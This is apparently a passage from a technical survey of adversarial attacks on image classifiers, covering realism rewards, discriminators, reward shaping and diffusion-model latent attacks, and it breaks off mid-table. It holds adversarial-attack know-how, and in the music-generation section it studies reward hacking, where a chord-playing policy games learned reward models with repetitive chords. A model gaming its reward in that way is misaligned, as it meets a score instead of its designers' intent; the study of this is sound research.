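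Realism losses outside the reward leave $-R$ unchanged and update the networks directly by gradient descent. The gradient passes through the discriminator and the generator, so it can be used to adjust every number in the latent code at once. But the loss is computed separately for each screen and doesn't account for later screens.

AdvRL-GAN updates the attack agent's encoder with both the negated reward and separate losses, so the two still compete. In a 1,000-step episode, the losses update the encoder 1,000 times and the reward updates it once. The balance between realism and attack success therefore depends on the episode length and learning rates as well as the loss weights.

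### Why a realism bonus is not shaping in the strict sense

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which terms one can add to a reward without changing the best policy. Give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over an episode of $T$ steps, almost everything cancels:

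$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

For tasks that end, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard condition that the potential is zero at every terminal state. Every policy that starts from $s_0$ then receives the same extra amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$, so their ranking stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the task, any change other than potential-based shaping or rescaling the whole reward can make a worse policy look best.

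The guarantee covers the best policy but not how easily an agent finds it. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives an example from a navigation task with lava, where the potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled so that it starts at −1. Halfway to the goal, a step forward earns at most 0.12 in shaping reward, while a step into the lava earns 0.5 because ending the episode raises the potential from −0.5 to 0. Over a whole episode, the agent collects the same discounted shaping reward whether it dies or reaches the goal, so only the task's own reward distinguishes the two outcomes.

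A realism bonus doesn't have the required form because it depends on the agent's action, which is the image it has just chosen to show, whereas a potential depends only on the state. An attacker could give the bonus this form by including the last image shown in the state and using its realism as the potential. Each step would then subtract the previous step's bonus, and the best attack would be the same as with no realism term. In a one-step episode, the shaping reward would be $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever image the agent chose.

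An attacker adds a realism term to the reward because the most successful attack may use unrealistic images. The term is a second objective, meant to give a weaker but more realistic attack a higher reward. It changes the best policy unless its weight is too small to matter or the most successful attack is already the most realistic one.

For the same reason, safeguards that protect the original objective would counteract a realism term. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, a method that shrinks the shaping rewards during training so that they no longer affect the policy by the end. If an attacker did this to a realism term, the reward would no longer favor realistic images at the end of training.

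### Choosing a weight

Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward as a vector with one component per objective. A weighted sum turns that vector into a single number, and the weights determine which policy gets the highest reward. Suppose an attacker can choose among three policies, with invented values for success (the share of images the target model misclassifies) and realism (an average score from 0 to 1). The reward is success $+\; w \times$ realism.

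| Policy | Success | Realism | Reward at $w = 0.25$ | Reward at $w = 1$ | Reward at $w = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 1.15 | 1.35 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 1.40 | 2.10 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 1.25 | 2.20 |

A wins while $w$ is below 0.5, B wins from there up to 1.6, and C wins above that. Moving $w$ from 0.49 to 0.51 cuts the success rate from 95% to 70%, while moving it from 0.51 to 1.59 changes nothing. An attacker who tries only a few weights could easily underestimate or overestimate the weight's effect.

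The attacker could instead require a realism of at least 0.5 and then maximise success, which rules out A and selects B. A requirement is easier to interpret than a weight because it describes the images rather than an exchange rate between two unlike quantities. It can also select policies that no weight would. For example, a fourth policy might have a success of 0.80 and a realism of 0.45. At every weight, either A or B earns more, but the fourth policy is the best choice if the attacker requires a realism of at least 0.4.

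The realism requirement must apply to each image, because an agent can meet a requirement on the average by mixing A and B. If it follows A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time, its average realism is exactly 0.5 and its success rate is 80%, which is higher than B's alone. But 40% of its images then come from A, whose average realism is only 0.20.

A Wasserstein critic complicates this choice because its score has no natural zero. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking under a weighted sum if all episodes have the same length, but it does change which images pass a fixed threshold. The attacker could set the threshold from real data, for example at the score that 95% of real images exceed.

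### AdvRL-GAN without its parts

Yu and Sun retrained advRL-GAN in six Atari games, leaving out one component each time. The table shows how the target's score and the distance between clean and adversarial screens changed, with the distance in units of 0.0001. A positive score change means the attack became weaker, and a positive distance change means the adversarial screens moved further from the clean ones.

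| Game | No discriminator | No $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ | No $\mathcal{L}_{\text{latent}}$ | No $\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | +6.1 / +3.4 | +27.6 / +6.0 | +2.8 / +4.7 | +34.4 / +6.5 |
| Pong | −8.6 / +28.1 | +32.6 / +3.6 | +33.0 / +6.0 | +32.2 / +15.7 |
| Chopper Command | +266.6 / +56.7 | +83.3 / +33.2 | +743.3 / +12.5 | +350.0 / +49.7 |
| Space Invaders | −551.0 / +423.6 | +88.0 / +7.7 | +177.5 / +6.8 | +151.5 / +8.1 |
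| MsPacman | −526.7 / +65.5 | +545.3 / +12.4 | +387.3 / +4.8 | +372.3 / +17.5 |
| Qbert | +390.0 / +26.9 | +670.0 / +8.6 | +635.0 / +0.6 | +570.5 / +3.5 |

The discriminator weakened the attack in Pong, Space Invaders and MsPacman. Without it, the Pong score fell from −12.07 to about −20.7, while the distance rose from 1.55 to about 29.7. Both figures are close to those of white-box FGSM with a limit of 0.003, which scored −21.00 at a distance of 30.00. The average change was still less than one of a screen's 256 brightness levels, so an attacker who only wanted to avoid visible changes might do better in Pong without the discriminator. In Space Invaders, removing the discriminator increased the change by about 11 brightness levels per pixel, much more than in Pong.

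In Breakout, Chopper Command and Qbert, removing the discriminator reduced both realism and attack success. In Chopper Command, for example, the distance rose from 18.15 to 74.85 and the target scored 267 more points. A simple trade-off between realism and success can't explain these results. The discriminator may have helped by keeping the generator's output stable enough for the attack agent to learn from.

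Removing any of the other three losses weakened the attack in every game. In Pong, the attack then had almost no effect, with the target scoring between 20.1 and 20.9, compared with 20.62 when unattacked. Without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, the loss meant to promote the target's least preferred action, the attack agent still earned the negated game score, yet the target scored 20.53, so the reward had almost no effect in Pong without this loss. In Breakout, the target scored about 66 without $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$, far below the unattacked 346, but that drop could come from the reward or from errors in the decoded screens. The ablation doesn't include a version without the reward, which would help to settle the question.

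The distances are harder to explain. They grew in all six games when $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ was removed, even though removing this attack term should let the generator copy the screen more exactly. In five of the six, removing the discriminator increased the distance more than removing $\mathcal{L}_{\text{norm}}$, the loss that measures distance directly. Yu and Sun retrained each reduced version for the same number of steps but don't mention retuning the weights of the remaining terms, so tuning may have favored the full version. Chance may also have affected the distances, as in the main scores.

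Like advRL-GAN, SEBA uses its discriminator as a loss and not as a reward, so we can only see the effect of including a realism score in the reward by looking at agents built for other tasks.

### A discriminator that can end the episode

*A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) trains an agent to change words so that a translation system fails. The agent reads each sentence from left to right and decides whether to replace each word with one that has a similar embedding. It edits a batch of 50 sentences at once.

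The discriminator sees the changed sentence together with the correct translation of the original, and estimates the probability that they still match. The reward has three parts:

- While at least one sentence survives, each step pays 0.5 times the discriminator's probability of a match, averaged over the batch. A sentence that the discriminator rejects earns nothing from then on.
- If the discriminator has rejected every sentence, the episode ends with a reward of −1.
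- If the agent reaches the last word, it also receives 10 times the relative drop in translation quality, as measured by BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations.

This design both weights realism in the reward and requires a minimum level of it. Suppose ten words remain, and a swap lowers the discriminator's probability from 0.95 to 0.85 for the rest of the sentence. Ignoring discounting, the agent loses $0.5 \times 0.10 \times 10 = 0.5$. If the swap cuts BLEU by 20%, the agent gains 2, so it should make the swap. But if the discriminator rejects the sentence, the agent loses both the remaining survival rewards and the final reward, however bad the translation is. The agent can't prolong the episode to collect more survival rewards, as it might in Breakout, because the length of the sentence fixes the number of steps.

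In one successful attack, the agent replaced a Chinese suffix for people with another that Zou and colleagues describe as having the same meaning. The original sentence said the authorities were holding the persons involved in a case, but the new translation said they were holding "the victim". Across seven combinations of languages and target models, people rated the changed sentences' similarity to the originals at 3.73 to 3.95 out of 5. A gradient-based search that changed a fifth of the words scored 3.23 to 3.88 and lowered translation quality about as much. The agent therefore did about as well without the target model's gradients, but this compares whole methods and doesn't isolate the discriminator's contribution.

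The discriminator was meant to judge whether a sentence had kept its meaning, but its examples of bad sentences were all those the current agent had produced, including any that had kept their meaning. It therefore learned to detect the agent's editing, which is only a rough guide to whether the meaning has changed.

### Rewards for agents that choose latent codes

*Controlling the Latent Space of GANs through Reinforcement Learning* (Abbasian, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, 2023) uses the simplest form of realism in the reward. Its agent receives an MNIST digit and a number to add to it, then picks a latent code from which a generator should draw the answer. The reward is a weighted sum of a classifier's output, which measures whether the digit is correct, and a discriminator's output, which measures whether it looks real. Both networks are trained before the agent starts. Unlike the terms in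 an attack on an accurate classifier, these two rarely conflict, because a well-drawn correct digit satisfies both.

Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, leave realism to the generator. Their agent looks for codes whose images a face recogniser assigns to a chosen person $y$, in order to study how much the recogniser reveals about its training data. Writing $T_i$ for the recogniser's confidence in person $i$, $s'$ for the new code and $a$ for the agent's action (also a code), the reward is

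$$2\log T_y(G(s')) + 2\log T_y(G(a)) + 8\log \max\{10^{-7},\; T_y(G(s')) - \max_{i \ne y} T_i(G(s'))\}$$

In the main experiments, each episode has one step and the new code equals the action, so the first two terms are identical. The last term has the largest effect on the reward. An image with 60% confidence in the right person and 30% in the runner-up gets a reward of −11.7, but lowering the runner-up's confidence to 5% raises the reward to −6.8. Whenever another person has the highest confidence, the last term stays at about −129 however large the gap is, so only the first two terms reflect whether the agent is getting closer.

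This reward would be a poor choice for finding adversarial examples, because the agent could succeed by drawing a real member of the target class. To prevent that, the reward needs a term like the auxiliary classifier term in Song and colleagues' loss. A discriminator would not replace this term, because a well-drawn member of the target class is also realistic.

### A discriminator against reward hacking

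In music generation, a discriminator in the reward has helped stop an agent from exploiting the other terms. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy to play chords under a live melody without knowing which notes come next. Learned reward models score how well the chords fit. A policy trained on those scores tends to repeat a few safe chords, which fit almost any melody but bore the musician. This is reward hacking, where the policy raises the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

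Wu and colleagues add a discriminator that compares the policy's chord sequences with human-written ones. The total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{coh}} + R_{\text{rules}} + R_{\text{adv}}, \qquad R_{\text{adv}} = -\log(1 - D(y))$$

where $R_{\text{coh}}$ measures how well the chords fit the melody, $R_{\text{rules}}$ penalises faults such as silence and long repetition, and $D(y)$ is the estimated probability that the chord sequence $y$ comes from the dataset. Monotonous chords now earn less because they are easy to tell from human ones.

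On the test melodies, the discriminator raised a measure of diversity from 20.8 to 26.6, close to the 27.9 of the human-written chords. Over three training runs with different random seeds, diversity averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it. Harmony, the share of time in which the melody note belongs to the chord, rose slightly from 0.476 to 0.497. So realism and the main goal improved together, probably because training without the discriminator had led to a poor solution that did well on neither.

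Doubling the weight on the discriminator didn't help further in Wu and colleagues' tests. Harmony fell to 0.456 and diversity fell slightly to 26.3. Doubling the weight on fit left both almost unchanged, at 0.494 and 26.7. These look like single runs. Harmony varied by about 0.017 between seeds, so its fall is probably real, but the smaller differences may be chance. The pattern resembles the three-policy example, in which some changes of weight do nothing and others replace the policy.

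### How an agent exploits a weak discriminator

A policy-gradient update makes rewarded actions more likely, whether the reward came from a realistic image or from a mistake by the discriminator. Latent codes that fool both the discriminator and the target model may be rare in a random sample, but when the agent finds one, it earns an unusually high reward, and the update makes similar codes more likely.

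The three policies show why adjusting the weight can't fix this. Suppose the discriminator wrongly gives A's poor images a realism of 0.80 instead of 0.20. With $w = 1$, A now earns 1.75 and B earns 1.40. B loses at every weight, and C overtakes A only when $w$ exceeds 4.3. Requiring a realism of 0.5 doesn't help either, because A appears to meet it. The attacker sees high success and high realism, with no sign of the error.

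Wu and colleagues saw a failure of this kind when they removed the rule-based penalties but kept the discriminator. The policy began to produce sequences that broke the format for writing chords, for example by omitting the "hold" symbols that should follow the start of a chord. A good discriminator should easily reject such sequences, because they never occur in the dataset. The policy may have produced them anyway because $R_{\text{adv}}$ can't fall below zero. The discriminator can therefore only withhold a bonus, and the policy can make up the loss through the other reward terms. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences solved the problem. When an attacker can state part of realism as an explicit rule, penalizing violations is safer than relying on a discriminator to learn the rule.

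An agent can also exploit the other networks in a reward. Han and colleagues judged their images with a separate classifier because images can overfit to the quirks of the one that supplies the reward. For a recogniser of 50 people, accuracy on the separate classifier peaked after 25,000 training episodes and then declined, which they attribute to overfitting. Images can also overfit to a discriminator with fixed weights, like the one in Casper and colleagues' patch attack.

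### A reward that keeps moving

The natural remedy is to keep training the discriminator on the agent's latest images, so that each trick stops working once the agent uses it often. But every update to the discriminator also changes the reward, and therefore the policy the agent should learn.

Suppose the discriminator learns that A's images are poor and returns their score to 0.20. With $w = 1$, A's reward drops from 1.75 to 1.15, and B becomes the best policy at 1.40. If the agent learns by REINFORCE with the recent average reward as its baseline, that baseline is still near 1.75. Until it falls below 1.40, each update after the agent tries B makes B less likely, even though B is now the best choice. Agents that learn from stored experience have a similar problem. Han and colleagues' agent can keep a million past steps with their rewards, which stay valid because the face recogniser never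 changes. With a learning discriminator, the stored rewards would go out of date unless the attacker recalculated them.

A discriminator can also improve too quickly, as in ordinary GAN training. If it gives one image a probability of 0.001 of being real and a better one 0.01, the rewards under $-\log(1-D)$ differ by only 0.009, which noise in the attack reward would easily hide. Under $\log D$, they differ by 2.3. The $\log D$ reward still guides the agent when all its images are bad, but it is always negative, so in a game it would encourage the agent to end the episode early.

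Zou and colleagues found that their discriminator could be too strong early in training and end episodes before the agent had explored much, so they end an episode only when all 50 sentences have failed. They also alternate between training the discriminator, for up to 80 rounds or until it reaches 85% accuracy, and training the agent for 120 rounds. Training stops once the discriminator has failed to get above 52% accuracy for 15 rounds in a row. By then it is practically guessing, either because the agent's changes are subtle or because the agent has found a lasting blind spot. We can't tell which from the accuracy alone, so Zou and colleagues' human ratings are important evidence.

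Wu and colleagues use a stricter schedule. For the first 200 steps, they update the discriminator once for every five updates to the policy. After that, they update it only once the policy has learned to fool it, when the average of $R_{\text{adv}}$ over the last three policy updates exceeds 1.0 (a probability of about 0.63 that the chords are real). Over 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator received 40 updates in the first phase and only 27 in the second. The reward function therefore stayed fixed for most of the training, which gave the policy time to learn from each version.

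Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *DIRECT*, train a discriminator on a moving target as well. It learns to tell an agent's current behaviour from its own best past episodes, and its output replaces or supplements the task's reward:

$$r^*_t = \chi\,D + (1 - \chi)\,r_t$$

The best past episodes improve during training, so a discriminator that converges too early would keep rewarding mediocre behaviour. In a small grid world with a reward at every step, DIRECT needed about 350,000 steps to find the best policy, compared with 200,000 for PPO, the standard algorithm it builds on. Altmann and colleagues attribute the delay to training two networks in turn. When the reward came only at the end of each episode, DIRECT was the only one of five methods that reliably learned to reach the goal. A shifting reward can therefore be worth the slower training when the original reward gives little guidance,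 which is often true of attacks on accurate models. Altmann and colleagues still list vanishing rewards as a risk for future work to reduce.

AdvRL-GAN avoids part of this problem by keeping the discriminator out of the reward, so a given game score always earns the attack agent the same reward. However, its generator changes at every step, partly in response to the discriminator. A code that once produced a damaging screen may later produce a harmless one, and the agent must then relearn which codes work.

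## Searching the latent spaces of diffusion models

Most of the GANs in these attacks generate one kind of picture, such as digits or faces, so testing a bird classifier would require a GAN trained on birds. Khine and colleagues list this dependence among the weaknesses of Latent-HSJA, the face attack built on StyleGAN2. More recent attacks avoid it by using diffusion models pretrained on large, varied image collections.

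### An image code and a chain of noisy codes

Stable Diffusion, a widely used public image generator, has two main parts. The first is an autoencoder. Its encoder $E$ compresses an image $x$ into a code $z_0 = E(x)$, and its decoder $G$ turns the code back into an image. For a 256 by 256 pixel image, the code is a 32 by 32 grid with four numbers at each position, so 4,096 numbers represent 196,608 pixel values.

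The other part is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from these codes. In training, it receives codes mixed with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_k}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step $k$ rises, so the last codes in the chain are practically pure noise. A network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step. In DDIM, a common deterministic version, the step is

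$$z_{k-1} = a_k z_k + b_k\,\epsilon_\theta(z_k, k, C)$$

where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are fixed numbers and $C$ is a condition such as a class name or a caption. An attacker can therefore change the finished code $z_0$, one of the noisy codes before it, or every code along the way.

DDIM inversion runs the DDIM step backwards to turn a photograph's latent code into a noisy code that denoises to roughly the same picture. It assumes that the predicted noise hardly changes between neighbouring steps. Combined with the encoder, it serves as an inverter without any new training.

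A GAN's generator has to turn any random code into a realistic image in a single pass. The autoencoder only has to reconstruct images, and the diffusion model only has to remove a little noise at a time, so both can probably learn more easily from very varied image collections. *IDATA* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same Stable Diffusion model to attack classifiers of everyday objects, bird species and cars.

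### Optimising the autoencoder's code

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, use only Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and leave out the denoising. Their attack, LTA, searches for a code $z$ that minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_T\left[\ell_{ce}\big(f(T(G(z))),\, y\big)\right] + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{|G(z)_i - x_i| - \varepsilon,\; 0\}$$

Here $f$ is a substitute classifier, $y$ the correct label, $T$ a random resizing and cropping, and $n$ the number of pixel values. The first part rewards errors that survive resizing, which matters because the decoder's images are larger than most classifiers' inputs. The second penalises pixel changes beyond $\varepsilon = 16/255$. The attack works as follows:

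1. Encode the photograph as $z_0$ and start from $z = z_0$.
2. Decode $z$ and make four randomly resized and cropped copies.
3. Compute the loss on these copies and update $z$ by gradient descent.
4. After every ten updates, blur the difference $z - z_0$ slightly to remove small artefacts.
5. Stop after 150 updates and decode the final code.

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs. This table shows how well images made against a ResNet50 fooled four other convolutional networks and four transformers. P2FA and BFA are pixel attacks that disturb a network's inner features, and DiffAttack optimises a noisy code. For LPIPS and FID, lower values mean better image quality.

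| Attack | Convolutional | Transformers | LPIPS | FID | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2FA | 94.5% | 68.1% | 0.232 | 121.1 | 22.7 |
| BFA | 91.6% | 72.8% | 0.271 | 111.2 | 2.2 |
| DiffAttack | 50.0% | 41.9% | 0.124 | 49.0 | 68.4 |
| LTA | 90.9% | 86.5% | 0.235 | 96.9 | 38.1 |

LTA transferred to transformers much better than the other attacks, but it transferred slightly less well to convolutional networks than both pixel attacks did. Encoding and decoding the photographs without search gave a success rate of only 10.2%, so LTA's success comes almost entirely from the search and not from the autoencoder's errors.

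However, LTA's images did not stay within the pixel limit of 16/255. Shaar and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the average squared pixel change grows. Changing every pixel value by 16/255 gives a PSNR of 24.0 decibels, so no image within the limit can have a lower PSNR. LTA's images averaged 22.3, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255. LTA had its highest overall success rate, 98.4%, with VGG-16 as the substitute, but its PSNR was then 18.8, or about 29/255. P2FA's images had a PSNR of 26.9 with the ResNet50, or about 11/255.

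Some of LTA's lead may therefore come from making larger changes. The autoencoder alone uses up much of the allowance, since its plain reconstructions differ from the photographs by about 13/255. The penalty also seems to have little effect, since the success rate stayed between 89.5% and 89.9% when Shaar and colleagues varied the limit from 4/255 to 32/255.

The blurring has a much larger effect. Without the blurring, the penalty or the random resizing, the search succeeded 96.8% of the time, with an FID of 122.1. Adding only the blurring cut the success rate to 82.0% and improved the FID to 85.0. Random resizing added little to the success rate without blurring, but with blurring it raised the rate from 82.0% to 90.3%.

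These results show that the decoder does not reliably produce realistic images. It was trained to reconstruct images from their codes, and LTA's loss does not keep the code typical of real photographs. In a small test, eight participants took only 19% of LTA's images for unmodified photographs, compared with 57% of DiffAttack's.

### Optimising a noisy code

An attacker can make more realistic images by changing a noisy code and letting the diffusion model denoise it. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, credits DiffAttack as the first attack to make adversarial examples with a diffusion model. DiffAttack inverts a photograph to a noisy code, then backpropagates the substitute classifier's loss through the denoising steps to that code. It also uses the diffusion model's attention maps, which record how parts of the picture relate to the caption and to each other. One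 loss term disrupts the link to the caption, and another preserves the picture's structure.

*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the inversion but drops the attention terms, so the attack no longer depends on the diffusion model recognising what the picture shows. A vision-language model writes a caption to guide the denoising, and the attacker can add any standard technique for improving transfer. Denoising takes 20 steps, and the attack changes a latent code only one or two steps from the end, which preserves most of the picture. The limit on the change starts small and gradually increases.

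They built the attack for a contest in fooling deepfake detectors, and it came first among 13 teams. The contest's score added up the structural similarity (SSIM, which is 1 for identical images) of every image that a detector accepted as real. An image that fooled no detector scored nothing, however realistic it was, whereas in a weighted sum realism can make up for failing to fool the detectors. The edits also can't change the true label, because an edited deepfake is still a deepfake.

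In a separate test, images made against a ResNet50 fooled a DenseNet121 every time, with an SSIM of 0.78. A pixel attack at almost the same SSIM succeeded 15% of the time. Pei and colleagues don't identify the pixel attack or say whether it used the same transfer techniques, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the latent space.

Going further back in the chain gives the attack more control over the picture but takes more memory, because backpropagation normally stores the intermediate results of every denoising step. Pan and colleagues avoid this by making each step exactly reversible. They keep two copies of the code, $z^x$ and $z^y$, and use each to denoise the other:

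$$u^x = a_k z^x_k + b_k\,\epsilon_\theta(z^y_k), \qquad u^y = a_k z^y_k + b_k\,\epsilon_\theta(u^x)$$

Given $u^x$ and $u^y$, the computer can solve the second equation for $z^y_k$ and then the first for $z^x_k$. A further reversible step mixes the copies to give the codes for step $k-1$. Because both steps are reversible, the computer can recompute earlier codes instead of storing them. At 20 steps from the end of a 50-step chain, recomputation cut peak memory from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes without reducing attack success, although it takes extra time.

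IDATA and four earlier diffusion attacks ran on the same 1,000 images. With a ResNet50 as the substitute model, IDATA fooled ten other models 62.7% of the time on average. The earlier diffusion attacks scored between 55.6% and 60.9%, and the better of two standard pixel attacks scored 48.7%. These rates include the images that the models misclassify without an attack, about 11% on average. IDATA also had the best (lowest) FID, 59.8, but the earlier DiffAdvMAP had nearly the same FID, 60.2, and a success rate of 60.9%. The evidence that diffusion attacks as a group beat these pixel attacks is therefore stronger than the evidence for IDATA's lead.

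Pan et al. and Shaar et al. both argue that their attacks transfer well because smooth, low-frequency changes affect features that different networks share. Their ablations don't fully support this. IDATA changes only the low-frequency part of the noisy code, and this restriction lowered its average success rate from 67.3% to 65.0%. Stronger blurring in LTA lowered its average from 97.8% to 82.3%. In both cases, removing fine detail made the images look better but the attack transfer worse. Smooth changes may still transfer better than pixel noise of the same size, but neither ablation tests that.

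### Steering every denoising step

Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, change the image slightly at every step instead of optimising one code. Their diffusion model works directly on pixels, so the noisy codes are noisy images. Each step first denoises towards the correct class $y$, using a prediction that exaggerates the difference the label makes:

$$\tilde\epsilon = (1 + s_c)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k, y) - s_c\,\epsilon_\theta(x_k)$$

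This gives a slightly cleaner image $\bar x_{k-1}$. The attack then moves it towards the target class $y_t$:

$$\tilde x_{k-1} = \bar x_{k-1} + s_a\,\sigma_k^2\,\nabla \log f(y_t \mid \bar x_{k-1})$$

where $f$ is the target model's probability, $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the random noise in that step, and $s_a = 0.3$ controls the strength of the attack.

The rule comes from Bayes' theorem. An ordinary denoising step draws the next image from a Gaussian. Conditioning on the target model predicting $y_t$ multiplies the density of that Gaussian by $f(y_t \mid x)$. If $\log f$ is roughly linear nearby, the product is another Gaussian with the same variance and its mean shifted by $\sigma_k^2$ times the gradient of $\log f$. The factor $s_a$ scales this shift.

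The two parts of the step have opposing effects, much like the terms in Song and colleagues' loss. Guidance towards $y$ keeps the image in the correct class, while the target model's gradient causes that model to misclassify it. A larger $s_a$ raises the success rate but lowers image quality.

The gradient may be unreliable early on, because the target model learned from clean photographs and $\bar x_{k-1}$ is still mostly noise. For face recognition, Huang and Tang therefore predict the finished image first and compute the gradient at that prediction. Their rule for classifiers omits this step.

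The full attack has two more parts. After finishing an image, it uses the target model's gradient to adjust the starting noise and runs the whole process again, three times in all. It can also copy content from a reference photograph. A saliency map $m$ marks the regions that matter most for the correct class, and each step blends in a noisy version of the photograph, $x^{ref}_{k-1}$:

$$x_{k-1} = (1 - m) \odot \tilde x_{k-1} + m \odot x^{ref}_{k-1}$$

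where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel.

Huang and Tang tested ScoreAdv on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and ten classifiers. With white-box access to a ResNet50, it fooled that model 97.6% of the time. The same adversarial images fooled the other nine models 51.2% of the time on average, compared with 49.7% for AdvDiff, an earlier attack that also steers the denoising, and 23.8% for PGD. When the attacks had white-box access to a Vision Transformer instead, ScoreAdv's lead over AdvDiff was larger, at 57.3% to 50.3%.

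The paper describes the attacks as targeted, but the transfer rates probably count any wrong answer as a success. PGD images made against the ResNet50 had a 41.4% success rate on one of the other models, which would be remarkably high if only one particular wrong class out of 1,000 counted.

ScoreAdv had the best image quality in the comparison, with an FID of 44.9 and an LPIPS of 0.124, though AdvDiffuser's FID was nearly as low at 45.4. ScoreAdv's PSNR of 30.8 corresponds to a typical pixel change of 7/255, so although the method can generate new pictures from noise, the images scored here are close copies of reference photographs. The method blends in the photograph at every step and the effect accumulates, so even a small $m$ can pull a region strongly towards the original.

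The results on faces look much better. Images made against one recogniser, IR152, fooled two others 83.9% and 97.5% of the time on the LFW dataset, while the best earlier attacks reached 26.3% and 24.0%. But the attack increases the image's similarity to a target person's face, and it might do so by making the face really look like that person. The recognisers would then be right, and we would expect them all to agree. The face results can't rule this out, because they include no image-quality scores and no check of whom people see in the images.

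Huang and Tang don't report a running time. Each image takes three rounds of 1,000 denoising steps, and each step runs the diffusion network twice, once with the label and once without. The gradient passes only through the target model, so unlike DiffAttack, the attack doesn't need to store the denoising chain.

ScoreAdv needs the gradient of the target model or of a substitute model. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) describes a black-box version of this approach, which uses the target's scores on a limited number of queries to update the image at each denoising step.

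### Training a diffusion model for the attack

LTA, IDATA and ScoreAdv all leave the pretrained networks unchanged. *Latent Danger Zone* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a diffusion model on adversarial examples, starting from Stable Diffusion. Its method, JAD, runs ordinary pixel attacks on a convolutional network (VGG-16) and a Vision Transformer, encodes the resulting images and adds random noise to the codes. It then trains the diffusion model only to predict that noise. Removing the noise leaves an adversarial code, so the model should learn to produce such codes, although Li and colleagues say that it learns to remove the adversarial changes.

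Three more loss terms tell the model where to make changes. JAD combines maps of the regions that each network relies on into a single map $A^T$. One term aligns the diffusion model's own attention map $A^G$ with it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = 1 - \frac{\langle A^G, A^T\rangle}{\|A^G\|_2\,\|A^T\|_2}$$

Another is meant to concentrate the changes in those regions, and the last penalises changes elsewhere. The idea is that weaknesses shared by two very different networks are likely to appear in others too.

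During the attack, JAD generates several candidate codes and keeps improving the most damaging one. On ImageNet, it fooled six target models 95.3% to 100% of the time, averaging 1 to 17 queries. MCG-Attack, the rival that needed the fewest queries on most of these models, succeeded 67.6% to 96.7% of the time, averaging 32 to 158 queries.

Those query counts are hard to reconcile with the method. Li and colleagues say they query the target model on each of five candidates per round, yet the median attack took one query. The count may cover only the final checks, or, as the printed algorithm suggests, substitute models may rank the candidates. The algorithm also applies the 16/255 limit to the latent code, where a change of that size can alter pixels by much more. JAD may therefore have had more freedom to alter the image than its rivals, and the paper reports no image-quality scores that would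 show whether it did.

The benefit of the attention maps is also uncertain. A small weight on the attention term made the attack weaker than no weight, a moderate weight gave the best results, and larger weights gave worse results than the moderate one. When Li and colleagues also used attention maps to guide the attack itself, it sometimes succeeded less often than an unguided search, so they left the maps out of that stage. They suggest that the maps misdirect the search when the target model relies on regions other than those the maps highlight.

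JAD takes a manageable amount of compute to train. Its training took 100 passes through the data, each about 115 minutes on a single graphics card, with a 50-step diffusion model. CDMA, an earlier method that trains a diffusion model from scratch, uses 2,000 steps.

### Realism without a discriminator

None of these attacks uses a discriminator, so the attacker doesn't have to train or balance one during the search, and the reward doesn't shift as the discriminator changes. The attacker still has to weigh realism against attack success by choosing the amount of blurring in LTA, the weight of a perceptual loss in IDATA or the guidance strength in ScoreAdv.

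The denoising steps seem to contribute more to realism than the decoder does. In Shaar and colleagues' test, DiffAttack's FID was about half of LTA's, but its adversarial examples transferred much less often, perhaps because denoising removes some of the adversarial change along with the unrealistic detail. The two attacks differ in other ways, such as LTA's random resizing, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of denoising.

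Like a fixed discriminator, a fixed diffusion model can have blind spots. DiffAttack and IDATA may be more likely to exploit them than ScoreAdv because, unlike ScoreAdv, they backpropagate through the denoising and can search for changes that the denoising does not remove.

Few experiments have tested whether diffusion attacks are better than GAN attacks. Huang and Tang argue that unstable training and a loss of variety make GAN images poorer, but they compare ScoreAdv only with pixel, colour and diffusion attacks. The experiments on LTA and IDATA don't include a GAN-based latent search either.

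Comparing success rates from separate papers is no substitute. Three of the papers tested DiffAttack with a ResNet50 as the substitute, each on 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, and got very different results:

| Model attacked | Shaar and colleagues | Pan and colleagues | Huang and Tang |
|---|---|---|---|
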